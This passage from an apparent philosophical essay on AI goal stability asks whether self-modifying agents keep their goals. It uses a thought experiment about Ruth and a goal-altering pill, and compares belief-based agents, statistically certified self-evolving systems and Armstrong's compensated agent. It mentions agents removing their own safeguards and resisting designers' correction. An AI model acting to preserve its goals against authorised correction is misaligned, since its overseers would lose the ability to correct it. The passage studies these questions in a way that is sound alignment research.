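How to keep an AI system's goals in place while it keeps learning is sometimes called the alignment stability problem. In online discussions of it, one objection is that proofs about successors don't apply to neural networks. A network's goals are spread across a very large number of learned connections rather than stated in a line of code, and further training may shift them without the system deciding to change them. Its understanding of a goal may shift too, as the sailor's understanding of "fish" did. A system could want to preserve its goals, as a realistic agent does, and still lose them gradually.

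Defenders of tiling research reply that its main purpose is to find out when one agent can justifiably trust another, and that it doesn't require a network to prove theorems about itself. If even an idealised version of an agent would want to remove its own safeguards, that is a reason to worry about the real one. This seems right, but we learn much less about a network from a positive theorem, because someone would first have to show that the network roughly satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

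Another response is to replace proofs with statistical tests and restrict what the system can change. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that keeps its main network frozen and modifies only a small added component and the software around it. Each change must pass a test whose guarantee holds however often the system repeats it, and all changes share a fixed allowance for error. The tests can only select among behaviours that the frozen network already produces. This restriction makes the guarantee more believable, but the guarantee doesn't cover the case the objection is about, in which the main network keeps learning.

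### When an agent predicts that its goals will change

In all the theorems above, the agent uses a utility function to judge changes to itself. A belief-based agent has no utility function, and its goals are predictions. For such an agent, the argument's second premise, that the agent judges changes by its current goals, must therefore refer to those predictions.

Suppose again that a goal needs a credence above 0.8. Ruth is 95 percent sure that she will make it to lunch if she doesn't take the pill and 10 percent sure if she does. If q is her credence that she will take it, her credence in the lunch is

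0.95(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.95 − 0.85q.

This falls below 0.8 once q is above about 0.18. Under Vazquez Nuñez's definition, the lunch then stops being Ruth's goal, although she hasn't taken the pill and still thinks she probably won't. An agent with the standard utilities would now have good reason to throw the pill away, but Ruth has lost the goal that would have given her that reason. If her body responds to what she expects, a higher q also makes her more likely to take the pill. Confidently predicting that her goals will change can then cause them to change, leaving her in bed with all her beliefs accurate.

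She would also satisfy van Fraassen's principle, since she already expects what she will expect later. But that principle has exceptions. If Ruth knows that after four glasses of wine she will be sure she can drive safely, she shouldn't be sure of it now, because the wine will have impaired her judgement and a crash could prove her wrong. To dismiss her later love of staying in bed in the same way, she would need a standard by which it is a mistake. Accuracy isn't such a standard, because staying in bed will match her prediction just as well as going to lunch would have.

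The best reply for the purely belief-based view is that an agent can predict its own resistance to a change. The former alcoholic expects to stay sober, and he also expects to pour away any bottle he finds in the house. If Ruth's beliefs about herself have the same structure, the offer of the pill makes her more confident that she will refuse it, and she refuses without having to compare two futures and find one worse. If someone tells her that most people in her position give in, she can reply that the forecast will apply to her only if she believes it.

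This agent resists, but another agent with equally accurate beliefs expects to take the pill and takes it. The definition gives no reason to be the first agent rather than the second. Ruth's resistance also depends on her confidence. If a salesman pushes her confidence past the unstable point in the model of the former drinker, she will help him change her.

Designers worry that the realistic agent will resist correction, but a belief-based agent that gives up a goal whenever it expects to lose it will give way to a thief as readily as to its designer. Armstrong's compensated agent, by contrast, is indifferent only to changes that its programmers have authorised, and it works hard for its present goal until they make one.

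In Ngo's belief webs, a drive can restore resistance to the pill. Suppose a drive pulls up Ruth's credence that she will have lunch with her mother. As in the race, the drive mostly moves the credence least constrained by evidence, which here is her credence that she will take the pill. That credence falls, and she refuses. Because the drive keeps pulling while her predictions change, it plays the same role as present utilities do for a realistic agent.

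The drive protects Ruth's goal only if it is tied to the lunch itself, or to something else that the pill wouldn't provide. If it acts on "I will feel pleasure tomorrow", and the pill would make her blissfully happy in bed, it pulls her towards taking the pill, and she behaves like the hedonistic agent.

A critic can say that such a drive is a utility function under another name, because it favours some outcomes over others independently of the evidence and, in Ngo's limit of vanishing drives, determines which option Ruth takes. Ngo's best answer is that a drive, unlike a utility function, acts on only a few beliefs, need not rank every possible outcome, and doesn't require Ruth to search for the best option. But the argument for goal preservation doesn't require a complete ranking. It requires only something that favours lunch over a day in bed and continues to do so when Ruth begins to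 expect that she will stay in bed. Desire played this role in the two-part picture.
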